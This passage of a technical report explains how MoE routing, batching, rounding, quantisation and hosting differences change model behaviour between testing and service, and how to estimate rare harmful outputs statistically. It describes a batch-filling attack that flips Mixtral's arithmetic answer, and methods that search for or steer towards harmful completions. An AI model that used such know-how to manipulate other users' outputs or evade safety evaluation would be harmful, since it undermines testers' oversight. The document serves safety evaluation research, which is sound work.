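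Patrick Leask, Lev McKinney and a colleague who posts as Jason reported in 2026 that emergent misalignment depends strongly on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter updates. Optimisers that concentrate the update in fewer directions caused more misalignment. Model size and family had little effect in their experiments, which conflicts with Schreiber and Goldstein's conclusion. If the optimiser matters this much, a training setup that suits one architecture better than another could create an apparent difference between dense and mixture-of-experts models.

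The effect is at least partly avoidable. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model several times during fine-tuning and found that it usually learned to write insecure code before it became misaligned. Among the seven runs with a significant effect, stopping at the last safe point preserved 93 per cent of the coding skill on average. Two had to be stopped earlier and kept 75 and 87 per cent. In the researchers' setup, OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate to 3 per cent of its default instead. That removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7 per cent of performance on the coding task.

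## How serving conditions change which experts are used

The software that serves a released model to many users groups their requests into batches, because a graphics processor can handle many tokens almost as quickly as a few. Other people's requests can then affect which experts process a user's tokens, even when the weights and the prompt are the same as in testing.

Serving conditions can change which experts are used for two reasons. In some systems, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens, and other users' tokens can fill the available places. In systems without such a limit, batch size slightly changes the rounding errors in the computation, which can decide between two experts with nearly equal scores.

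### Experts with a fixed capacity

Many early expert models capped the number of tokens per expert so that no expert would hold up the others. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, give the usual rule. If a batch contains N tokens and the router selects k of n experts for each, the capacity of one expert is

capacity = C × k × N / n, rounded to a whole number.

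If tokens were spread evenly, each expert would receive kN/n of them, so C = 1 leaves no room for imbalance and a larger C leaves some. In the simplest version, each expert takes tokens in batch order until it is full. A token routed to a full expert either goes to another expert or continues to the next layer without the full expert's contribution.

Hayes and colleagues showed that an attacker could exploit this rule. They placed the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=" last in a batch of eight prompts with 12 tokens each. Mixtral's standard code has no capacity limit, so they added one of 38 tokens per expert. At first, the model's most likely next token was "2", at 25.9 per cent. The researchers then changed tokens in the other seven prompts at random and kept the changes that made the correct answer less likely. By the sixtieth round, those prompts had filled one expert, so it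 could not process one of the arithmetic prompt's tokens, and the model's most likely answer became "1".

Hayes and colleagues found that the attack failed when they removed the capacity limit, raised it to half the tokens in the batch, or put the arithmetic prompt first. The attacker also had to see the model's output scores and control the order of the batch. They present the attack as a proof of concept in a toy setting, but ordinary requests could also displace tokens without an attacker. Dense layers have no experts to fill up, so the problem is specific to mixture-of-experts models, and only affects systems that enforce a capacity limit.

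### Rounding errors and near-ties

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

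Serving software splits long sums into pieces that run in parallel, and it often chooses the split based on batch size. The same batch produces the same result every time. But batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control, so the same prompt can give them different results at different times. This also happens with dense models, even under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most probable next token instead of sampling at random.

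In a mixture-of-experts model, the rounding errors can also change which experts run. Suppose two experts are nearly level for the last place in a layer, with exact scores of 1.0312 and 1.0309. Many models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078125 apart. Both scores round to 1.03125, so they tie. If the software always breaks ties the same way, the same expert runs each time. But another program may break the tie differently, and a shift of about 0.004 in either score before rounding would remove the tie.

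Many systems compute router scores at higher precision, usually 32 bits, which removes most exact ties and easily separates 1.0312 from 1.0309. Near-ties can still flip because the router's input, the hidden state, carries rounding errors from all the earlier layers. If those errors lower the first score by 0.0002 and raise the second by the same amount, the scores become 1.0310 and 1.0311, and the second expert runs instead of the first. This swap can then change the routing in later layers.

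A dense model has no experts to swap, but changing the batch size can still change its preferred next token when two candidates are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small dense model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 32,640 text positions, first one sequence at a time and then in batches of 32. The preferred next token changed at 62 positions (0.19 per cent), and at each of these the top two tokens had scores within 0.05 of each other. In a second run, which compared number formats, there were 320 changes in bfloat16, 45 in the more precise float16 and none in 32-bit arithmetic.

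Rare changes to single tokens add up over a long answer. If each token had a 0.3 per cent chance of changing, a 500-token answer would have a 78 per cent chance of containing at least one change, and everything after that change would continue from different words. Mixture-of-experts models have the same near-ties at the output and more in every expert layer, so we should expect them to vary more, though how much more has to be measured.

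### Measurements with dense comparisons

Striking examples of varying outputs from mixture-of-experts models often lack a comparison with a dense model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt. But dense models can vary considerably too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests in which the dense Qwen3-8B gave as many as 18 different outputs in 50 trials.

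Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared the two kinds of model directly. He ran one prompt under five conditions: alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. In the first sweep, the dense Qwen3-8B gave two distinct completions and Qwen3-30B-A3B gave four. The contrast shrank when he repeated the sweep five times and added two models:

| Model | Architecture | Distinct completions, repeated sweeps |
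|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | 3.8 on average |

One of the dense models varied as much as one of the mixture-of-experts models. The study has a single author and covers four models and one prompt, and the models differ in size, family and serving code. Verma also did not record which experts ran, so the test cannot show that changes in routing caused the extra variation in gpt-oss-20b. He concludes only that the mixture-of-experts models he tested were at least as sensitive to the batch as the dense ones.

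Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared which experts the same model used in two different programs. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in SGLang, a serving program, and then passed the same text through Megatron, a training program. Although the weights were identical, about 10 per cent of the routers' selections differed between the two programs, and 94 per cent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. If the differences had been independent across the model's 48 layers, over 99 per cent of tokens would have been affected, so the differences seem to cluster somewhat on certain tokens.

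The researchers then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the two programs' token probabilities differed, and compared this with the result for the dense model Qwen3-8B. In a further run, they made Megatron use the experts that SGLang had selected.

| Model | Divergence between the two programs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, each program selecting its own experts | 0.00154 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the same experts in both | 0.00075 |
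| Qwen3-8B, dense | 0.00064 |

The mixture-of-experts model diverged more than twice as much as the dense one, and using the same experts removed nearly 90 per cent of the excess. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model, but fell to roughly the dense model's level once the experts matched. The two models differ in size, but the run with matched experts changed only the routing, which is good evidence that route flips caused most of the difference.

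However, routes differ more between two programs than between two batch sizes in the same program. The 94 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often routes change between test and service when both use the same software. The average divergence was also small in absolute terms, even though nearly every token's route changed somewhere. Most swaps must have had little effect on the next token, which fits the earlier finding by Yoon and colleagues that plausible alternative experts usually work about as well.

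### The same mismatch during training

In reinforcement learning, a serving program generates answers, a scoring rule rates them, and a training program adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. To do this, the training program recomputes the probability of each token in the answer. If its router selects different experts than the serving program used, the recomputed probability comes from a different computation than the one that produced the token, and the training program adjusts experts that were not used to generate the answer.

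Ma and colleagues propose a remedy called Rollout Routing Replay. The serving program records the experts it selected for each token in each layer, and the training program runs the same ones. Suppose the serving program used experts 2 and 7, but the training program's router would now pick 2 and 5. With replay, the training program still runs 2 and 7. It computes their weights from its own current scores s, so that expert 2 receives

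g₂ = exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + exp(s₇)).

The router can therefore continue to learn how to weight the two experts. In the following comparisons, both columns used the same training algorithm:

| Model and task | Best score without replay | Best score with replay | Training step at which the run without replay collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B base model, mathematics | 61.7 | 70.7 | 105 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B after instruction training, mathematics | 62.2 | 71.8 | 60 |
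| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software repair | 31.8 | 38.6 | 90 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, mathematics | 23.6 | 26.4 | 100 |

None of the runs with replay collapsed, and replay slowed training by only about 3.5 per cent. A different training algorithm, GSPO, also stayed stable without replay. In one setting, it scored 66.8 on the mathematics tests without replay and 69.0 with it.

Replay does nothing for dense models, and later engineering reports disagree about how much it helps mixture-of-experts models. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) says that, of the changes specific to mixture-of-experts models, replay is the most important for stable reinforcement learning. In *Relax* (2026), replay reduced the mismatch in Qwen3-30B-A3B by about 38 per cent, but the model's rewards rose along the same curve with and without it. Replay may add little to a training run that would have stayed stable anyway. *Miles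 v0.1* (2026) adds that it may also do little when generation and training run asynchronously, because the two copies of the model then differ for other reasons as well.

Replay also leaves some of the mismatch in place. *Stale but Stable* (2026) points out that the hidden states, the experts' weights and the results of later layers can still differ. According to *Router Drift Control* (2026), replay also biases the training updates, because they improve the answer that the recorded experts would give, although the current router might select others. The released model uses its own router without recorded routes, so replay can stabilise training without making the model's routes any more stable in service.

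### Compressed models and hosting providers

The company that hosts an open-weight model is often not the one that tested it, and may compress the weights from 16 bits to 8 or 4 to save memory. This compression, called quantisation, changes the computation far more than a change of batch size does.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) measures how much of the effect of compression on a model's decisions comes through the router. The researchers ran compressed versions of OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B twice, once normally and once with the original model's router scores, which fixed both the selected experts and the weight given to each. They compared how often each run reached a different decision from the original model. At 4 bits, routing accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the changed decisions, even though 40 to 57 per cent of the expert sets had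 changed. At 8 bits, it accounted for 48 to 66 per cent of the changed decisions.

The discontinuity at the cut-off would explain this pattern. As a disturbance shrinks, its smooth effects shrink with it. Expert swaps become rarer, but the effect of each swap stays the same size, so swaps account for a growing share of the remaining effect. Rounding errors are smaller still, and when they were the only disturbance, routing explained most of the excess that Ma and colleagues measured.

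However, swaps seem to change decisions about as often as any other disturbance that shifts the model's probabilities equally far. Fixing the routes typically moved the ratio of changed decisions to the overall shift in probabilities by only 1.5 per cent. The researchers added this experiment after their main study and did not preregister it. Their routers also ran in bfloat16, so exact ties may account for part of the share at 8 bits.

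Differences between hosting providers can be much larger than any of these effects. Karvonen and colleagues cite Moonshot's checks on companies that hosted Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, which found that some matched the reference version's use of tools only 61 to 72 per cent of the time. They also cite a bug in Anthropic's own service that stopped the most likely tokens from being sampled. The model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the company took weeks to detect the bug. Neither case separates the router's effect from other causes, and the second, as described, had nothing to do with experts.

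At least one such comparison, a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues that Verma cites, covers safety behaviour. The study kept the weights, prompts, precision and hardware fixed and changed only the serving program. Accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five programs for one model, and the success rate of jailbreaks varied by 8.9 points. Some of the variation came from default settings that a provider could correct, and some came from numerical differences. Verma's summary does not give the models' architecture, so the result supports testing the hosted version of any model, whether dense or mixture-of-experts.

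Karvonen and colleagues developed Token-DiFR, a method that lets an outsider check whether a provider runs the model it claims to run. Language models usually pick the next token by adding random noise to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same random seed, they add the same noise, and over 98 per cent of their tokens match. When the tokens differ, the checker measures how far the provider's token scored below the checker's choice. A small gap suggests rounding, while repeated large gaps suggest another model, another precision or a bug. The method distinguished models compressed to 4 bits from correct ones almost perfectly after 300 tokens.

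Karvonen and colleagues tested the check on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the dense Llama 3.1 8B, using two types of graphics processor. Harmless differences between the processors obscured a small change in Qwen's sampling temperature (from 1.0 to 1.1), but the check reliably detected the same change in Llama. When both sides used the same type of processor, the check worked about equally well for the two models. Route flips could explain the extra noise in Qwen, but the models also differ in other ways. A match shows only that the provider runs the specified model, so a tester still has to find out how that model behaves.

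### From changed text to changed conduct

Counting distinct texts greatly overstates how often the result changes, because two answers can differ in wording and both be correct. Verma ran the dense Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K problems with two implementations of attention. The texts differed on 55.1 per cent of the problems, while accuracy was 90.2 per cent with one implementation and 92.6 per cent with the other. The error rates of 9.8 and 7.4 per cent add up to 17.2 per cent, so at most that share of the problems had a wrong answer in either run. On at least 37.9 per cent of the problems, therefore, the model gave two different texts that were both correct.

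Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether batch size affects refusals by comparing a model's answers to the same prompts at different batch sizes, using greedy decoding. In three small models, the automatic scorer's verdict changed on 0.51 per cent of safety prompts and 0.14 per cent of ordinary questions. Kadadekar read 63 of the suspected changes and found that only 17 were real. In most of the others, the scorer had made a mistake, such as counting two differently worded refusals as a change. The corrected rate was about 0.16 per cent, or one prompt in 600, so the original figures overstated any special weakness in safety behaviour.

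The apparent weakness disappeared in a larger test of 15 models, where safety verdicts changed about as often as other verdicts (a ratio of 0.94). The rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39 per cent across models, and the models whose wording varied most also had the most changes in refusals. Variation in wording is therefore a useful warning sign, though a poor measure of changes in behaviour.

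The changes had no consistent direction. In the 15-model test, 159 answers went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In another test, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were in the unsafe direction. Kadadekar found no overall effect in that test, but could not have detected one smaller than 4.7 percentage points and could confirm batch sharing for only about a fifth of the requests.

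Kadadekar reviewed the 63 cases alone, and the only models he names are small and dense. Because dense models have no experts, his results show that batching can change refusals even without expert routing. They don't show how often this happens in a large mixture-of-experts model, where route flips add a further disturbance. Researchers could measure this by running the same prompts at several batch sizes, recording which experts are used, and rerunning the changed cases with the original routes. The evidence so far suggests a low rate, but a service that handles millions of requests would encounter even rare changes.

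### Computing independently of the batch

Thinking Machines Lab removes the cause with batch-invariant computation, in which the software adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This requires changes to matrix multiplication, attention and the rescaling of hidden states. The fixed order is slower because the software can no longer pick the fastest way to split each sum.

LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, reports a slowdown of 61.5 per cent for the original version and about 34 per cent on average for its own. With the fixed order, Qwen3-8B gave only one distinct output in each of LMSYS's tests. LMSYS recommended this mode mainly for debugging and reproducible research, and as of September 2025 the mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models.

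Batch-invariant computation can also stabilise refusals. Kadadekar took 55 prompts on which a verdict had seemed to change and reran them on one server. Ordinary computation produced 22 changed verdicts, but with batch-invariant computation all the verdicts and the full text stayed the same.

Batch-invariant computation helps testing only if the provider also uses it in service, with the same software and hardware, and accepts the slowdown there too. Different processors or serving programs can still produce different results. A developer who tests in the reproducible mode but serves the model in the faster one has tested only one of the routes that users' tokens may take. Batch-invariant computation also does not make the selected experts any better.

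Other remedies also have drawbacks. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens with 32-bit arithmetic, but it needs about twice the memory and computation. They also trained small dense models to widen the gap between the most likely next token and the alternatives. The share of mathematics answers that differed between batch sizes fell from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.9 points. This training does not address near-ties between experts.

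Testers can also miss the variation by accident. In one of Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's dense models, sequences of 512 tokens gave exactly the same results at every batch size they tried. With 384 tokens, batches of 8 and 16 changed the results at more than half of the positions, while a batch of 32 changed none. A tester who checked only the 512-token sequences would have concluded that the model was reproducible.

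## How many tests it takes to see a rare behaviour

A developer can miss a behaviour because it is rare, even when testing the model on exactly the software and hardware that users will get. How rare a behaviour the tests can rule out depends mainly on how many tests the developer runs.

### What clean tests rule out

Suppose every test has the same probability p of showing the behaviour, whatever the other tests show. The probability that all n tests come out clean is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is the value of p at which a clean result would still occur 5 per cent of the time:

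(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

If a behaviour doesn't appear in 10,000 tests, its rate may still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, 100 million requests would produce 30,000 cases. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a case. If the true rate is one in a million, 10,000 tests have a 1 per cent chance of showing the behaviour at least once.

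An unusual route could produce a rate this low. Suppose 1 prompt in 100,000 takes such a route, and the model then misbehaves in 10 per cent of its answers. The overall rate is one in a million, or about 100 cases in 100 million requests. A random set of 10,000 prompts has a 90 per cent chance of containing no prompt that takes the route, in which case sampling more answers would not help. Nearly all the testing would go into finding such a prompt, because 29 answers to it would then give a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour.

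The arithmetic would be the same for a dense model that misbehaves 10 per cent of the time after a phrase that occurs in 1 prompt in 100,000. A router matters here only if it makes such cases more common or harder to find.

The 3/n limit also requires the scorer to recognise the behaviour whenever it occurs. If the scorer misses half the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n. Near-copies of one prompt do not count as separate tests, because they are likely to give the same result.

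### Many answers to the same prompt

Most safety tests sample one or a few answers per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five dense models on 313 harmful questions without jailbreak wording and sampled 10,000 answers per question. The table compares the single answer from greedy decoding with the 10,000 sampled answers.

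| Model | Questions with a harmful greedy answer | Questions with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A language model scored the answers, and with so many samples even rare scoring errors matter. A scorer that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 per cent of the questions, even if every answer was harmless. But this scorer flagged answers to only 17.9 per cent of the questions for Olmo-3-7B. If its error rate is similar for every model, scoring errors cannot explain most of the increase for the Llama models.

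Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B have no router, but they too refuse nearly every time and occasionally give a harmful answer. The two models look equally safe when tested with greedy decoding, yet differ by 10 points after 10,000 samples. A test with few samples can therefore miss rare harmful answers and fail to tell two models apart.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous prompts

Prompts that have never produced a harmful answer can still differ in how likely they are to produce one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these differences to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. They first estimate each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. They can do this by sampling many answers and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is one fixed sentence,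 they can compute its probability directly from the model's output probabilities.

They then convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the statistics of very large and very small values, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then near the top

ln S = aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert ψ back into a probability.

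Suppose the highest elicitation probability among 1,000 prompts is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. A straight line through these two points implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the exponent by 4/6. The forecast for the highest probability is then 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2 per cent, among 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7 per cent, among 100,000. A tester who sampled one answer to each of the original 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

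The same fitted tail also gives a forecast of aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. This risk can be high even when no single prompt is very likely to produce the behaviour. If each of 100,000 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the aggregate risk is 63 per cent.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 prompts per topic, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with the results for the rest. They tested Claude models on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The baseline in the table fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts instead of fitting a line to the top ten scores.

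| Forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, dangerous substances | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous substances, from 1,000 prompts | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |
| Share of prompts above a set danger level, from 1,000 prompts | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Worst prompt, multiple-choice questions with no failure in testing | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.9 |

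In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86 per cent of those for dangerous substances fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. The reported share for the worst prompt was 72 per cent. If that share and the typical error of a factor of 50 describe the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the forecasts were too low only 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the baseline.

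Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. In 75 per cent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would produce the keyword more than half the time.

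The forecasts extended at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million requests is a gap of five. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far, but generating enough prompts to confirm this would be too expensive.

### When users send different prompts

Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, and they did not study what happens when they don't. A tester can still allow for a limited difference. If no kind of prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the rate of the behaviour is at most ten times as high in use, so the upper limit on that rate after n clean tests rises from 3/n to 30/n. If users send a kind of prompt that never appears in the tests, no such factor exists and clean tests set no limit. Replaying real conversations can bring test prompts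 closer to actual use, but people will also use a new model for new things.

Even small differences in wording can change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found that this often happened when they had another model reword 309 of their harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. Phi-4 is a dense model, so wording can have a large effect without a change of experts.

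A forecast can also fail when the source of the prompts stays the same. In the route example, a test of 1,000 prompts has only a 1 per cent chance of including one that takes the unusual route. If the test includes none, the ten highest scores come from ordinary prompts, and the fitted line describes only those. Among 100,000 prompts, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one takes the route and has an elicitation probability of 10 per cent, whereas the forecast in the earlier example would have been 1.7 per cent.

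Expert swaps could plausibly create such a separate group of prompts, since an output can jump at the cut-off where one expert replaces another, and removing experts from OLMoE's last layer severely damaged predictions for a small share of tokens. A trigger phrase could create a similar group in a dense model. Jones and colleagues did not compare architectures, and Anthropic has not said whether the Claude models they tested contain experts. Researchers could test this directly by using the same prompts to make forecasts for a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model, then checking whether the mixture-of-experts forecasts had more large errors.

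Changing the serving software also alters what the tests cover, because it changes which experts process some tokens. Most of these routing changes are harmless, but a few harmful ones could be enough to push a rare behaviour above a limit of one in a million.

### Making rare answers more common

Angell and colleagues need fewer samples because they sample from a version of the model that misbehaves more often. They create it by activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states that points from harmless examples towards harmful ones. They then correct for the steering with importance sampling. If P(x) is the probability of answer x in the original model and Q(x) is its probability in the steered one, each harmful answer counts as P(x)/Q(x) and each harmless one as zero. The average over all sampled answers estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer.

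Suppose harmful answers make up 1 in 10,000 of the original model's output and 1 in 5 of the steered model's, and that steering makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor. Each harmful answer from the steered model then counts as 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. Of 500 steered answers, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is the original model's rate. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model instead would have a 95 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answer.

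In tests on dense models with up to 14 billion parameters, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their reference values came from 10,000 direct samples per question, so the comparison is weak evidence of how accurate the method is for much rarer answers. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling. The method also needs access to the weights and a scorer that recognises harm.

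The correction works well only if the steered model produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the original produces two kinds and the steered model produces almost only one of them, the estimate will usually be too low.

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how closely such methods reproduce a model's real rare answers. They drew 50 million short answers to each of 20 ordinary prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and searched the resulting billion answers for seven behaviours, such as swearing or repeating a word three times in a row. From these they chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with rates from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000. A method had to produce the behaviour in at least 10 per cent of its answers, and the researchers measured how far its examples differed from the real ones.

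No method both gave accurate results and needed few model runs. Results from writing special instructions or steering the model stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Fine-tuning the model on real examples of the behaviour continued to improve results, but took about a million runs to catch up. For instance, when someone asks what "get sandbagged" means, the model swears in about 1 answer in 18,000. Steering produced strings of broken words with some profanity, unlike any of the real examples shown. Fine-tuning came much closer to the real examples after 3.7 million runs, but ordinary sampling would have found about 200 real examples in the same number of runs.

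Angell and colleagues also base their estimates on steering, and in *PosteriorBench* the methods that produced less realistic examples also gave less accurate rates. The two papers need not conflict, because steering worked for some behaviours and failed for others, and researchers already know a good direction for refusal in dense models. Angell and colleagues also blend the steered model with the original, which made the examples more realistic in *PosteriorBench* too. A tester who steers towards a less familiar behaviour should first check the estimate against direct sampling in a case where the behaviour is common enough to measure.

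### Climbing towards severe cases

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method of searching for rare prompts that needs only a model's answers, not its weights. RareTrap requires a score for how severe each answer is, for which Eshra and colleagues used its length and the amount of repetition in it.

RareTrap starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 with the most severe answers, and makes small random changes to these to find 900 more prompts at least as severe. It then keeps the top tenth again and repeats the process. Each round multiplies the probability by 0.1, so the final estimate still refers to the original random prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the threshold rose from 492 tokens to 1,022, 2,243 and finally 6,000. The estimate was 2.33 in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 ×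 0.233). This took 3,700 answers, and the same number of direct tests would have found fewer than one such case on average.

Prompts in RareTrap are strings of 40 tokens. A small helper model turns random numbers into tokens through its own vocabulary, so the choice of helper changes which prompts are likely. The estimates for five of the models, for answers of at least 20,000 tokens, show how much this matters:

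| Model | Architecture | Model serves as its own helper | Qwen3-0.6B as helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Mixture of experts | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Dense | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Dense | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B | Dense | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 0.3% | 0.4% |

The estimate for gpt-oss-20b fell to about a seventeenth of its earlier value when only the prompts changed. With Qwen3-0.6B as the helper, the estimate is within the range of the dense models, so these results don't suggest that experts make endless answers more likely. Eshra and colleagues warn that the figures apply to these artificial prompts and don't show how often users would encounter the behaviour. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the provider's safety filter blocked 73 per cent of the starting prompts.

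Eshra and colleagues found that RareTrap agreed with direct sampling in the four cases they compared, but they did not validate it for much rarer behaviours. The method also depends on milder cases leading towards severe ones, as slightly shorter answers can lead to a long one. Some behaviours, such as an agent deleting a database, either happen or don't, with no milder cases in between. If a behaviour appears only when a token crosses the cut-off between two experts, the severity score might stay flat until then, leaving the search with nothing to guide it.

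The methods differ in what a tester must have before starting:

| Work | What the tester needs in advance | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | A named behaviour and test prompts from the same source as later ones | Forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts |
| Angell and colleagues | A named behaviour, a scorer and the model's weights | Rates around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples per prompt |
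| Eshra and colleagues | A graded severity score and a fixed source of prompts | Over-long and repetitive answers, at rates down to about 2 in 10,000 |
| Xun and colleagues | A rule that recognises the behaviour | Realism of rare examples, at rates down to 1 in 100,000 |

All of them work only if the tester can name the behaviour, so a developer could not have used them to anticipate emergent misalignment before anyone had observed it.

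### Estimating how much remains unseen

Testers can estimate how often something new will turn up without knowing what it is. They sort n transcripts into types and count the types that appear exactly once, f₁. The Good-Turing estimate is then

probability that the next transcript belongs to an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n.

The mathematician I. J. Good published it in 1953, and credited it to Alan Turing's wartime work on the Enigma codes.

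This works because the next transcript relates to the n already collected in almost the same way as each of those relates to the others. A collected transcript's type is missing from the others if and only if that type appears once in the whole set, which is true of a share f₁/n of the transcripts. The chance that the next transcript is of a new type is therefore about f₁/n.

Suppose a developer finds 40 types of behaviour that each appear exactly once in a million test transcripts. The estimated chance that a new transcript shows an unseen type is then 40 / 1,000,000, or 4 in 100,000. At that rate, about 4,000 out of 100 million similar requests would show a type that never appeared in testing.

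The guaranteed margin of error is much wider than the estimate. According to a result by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates, the true probability differs from f₁/n by at most

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

with a probability of at least 1 − γ. For a million transcripts and γ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.005, or 125 times the estimate of 4 in 100,000. The guarantee covers every possible distribution of types, and the actual error is usually much smaller. But a developer who needs a guarantee cannot simply report the estimate. Nor does a count of zero mean that nothing is left to find.

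The estimate also depends on how testers sort the transcripts. If every transcript counts as its own type, f₁/n is 1 and the next transcript is certain to be a new type. If there are only two types, acceptable and unacceptable, both may soon appear more than once, and the estimate then falls to zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gives a milder example, in which counting paraphrases of the same answer as separate types raises the estimate because more types appear only once.

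In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) first sorted about 1,500 recordings from wearable motion sensors into 14 activities. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44 types, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. The estimated share of situations with too few examples rose with each refinement, although the recordings stayed the same.

Routes are a poor choice of type for a Good-Turing estimate on a mixture-of-experts model. At least 74 per cent of the tokens in Gu and colleagues' sample took a route that no other token in the sample took, so the estimated probability that the next token takes a new route would be at least 74 per cent. An estimate that high may reflect only harmless variety.

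Unseen types could still do serious harm when the estimate is low, because f₁/n bounds only how often they occur. The 4,000 new cases in the example could all be odd formatting, or a handful could be attacks on other people's computers. Pal and colleagues propose weighting each type by the harm it could cause. This works for rare types that are already known, but the tester would have to guess the weight for a type nobody has seen.

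### Deciding when to stop

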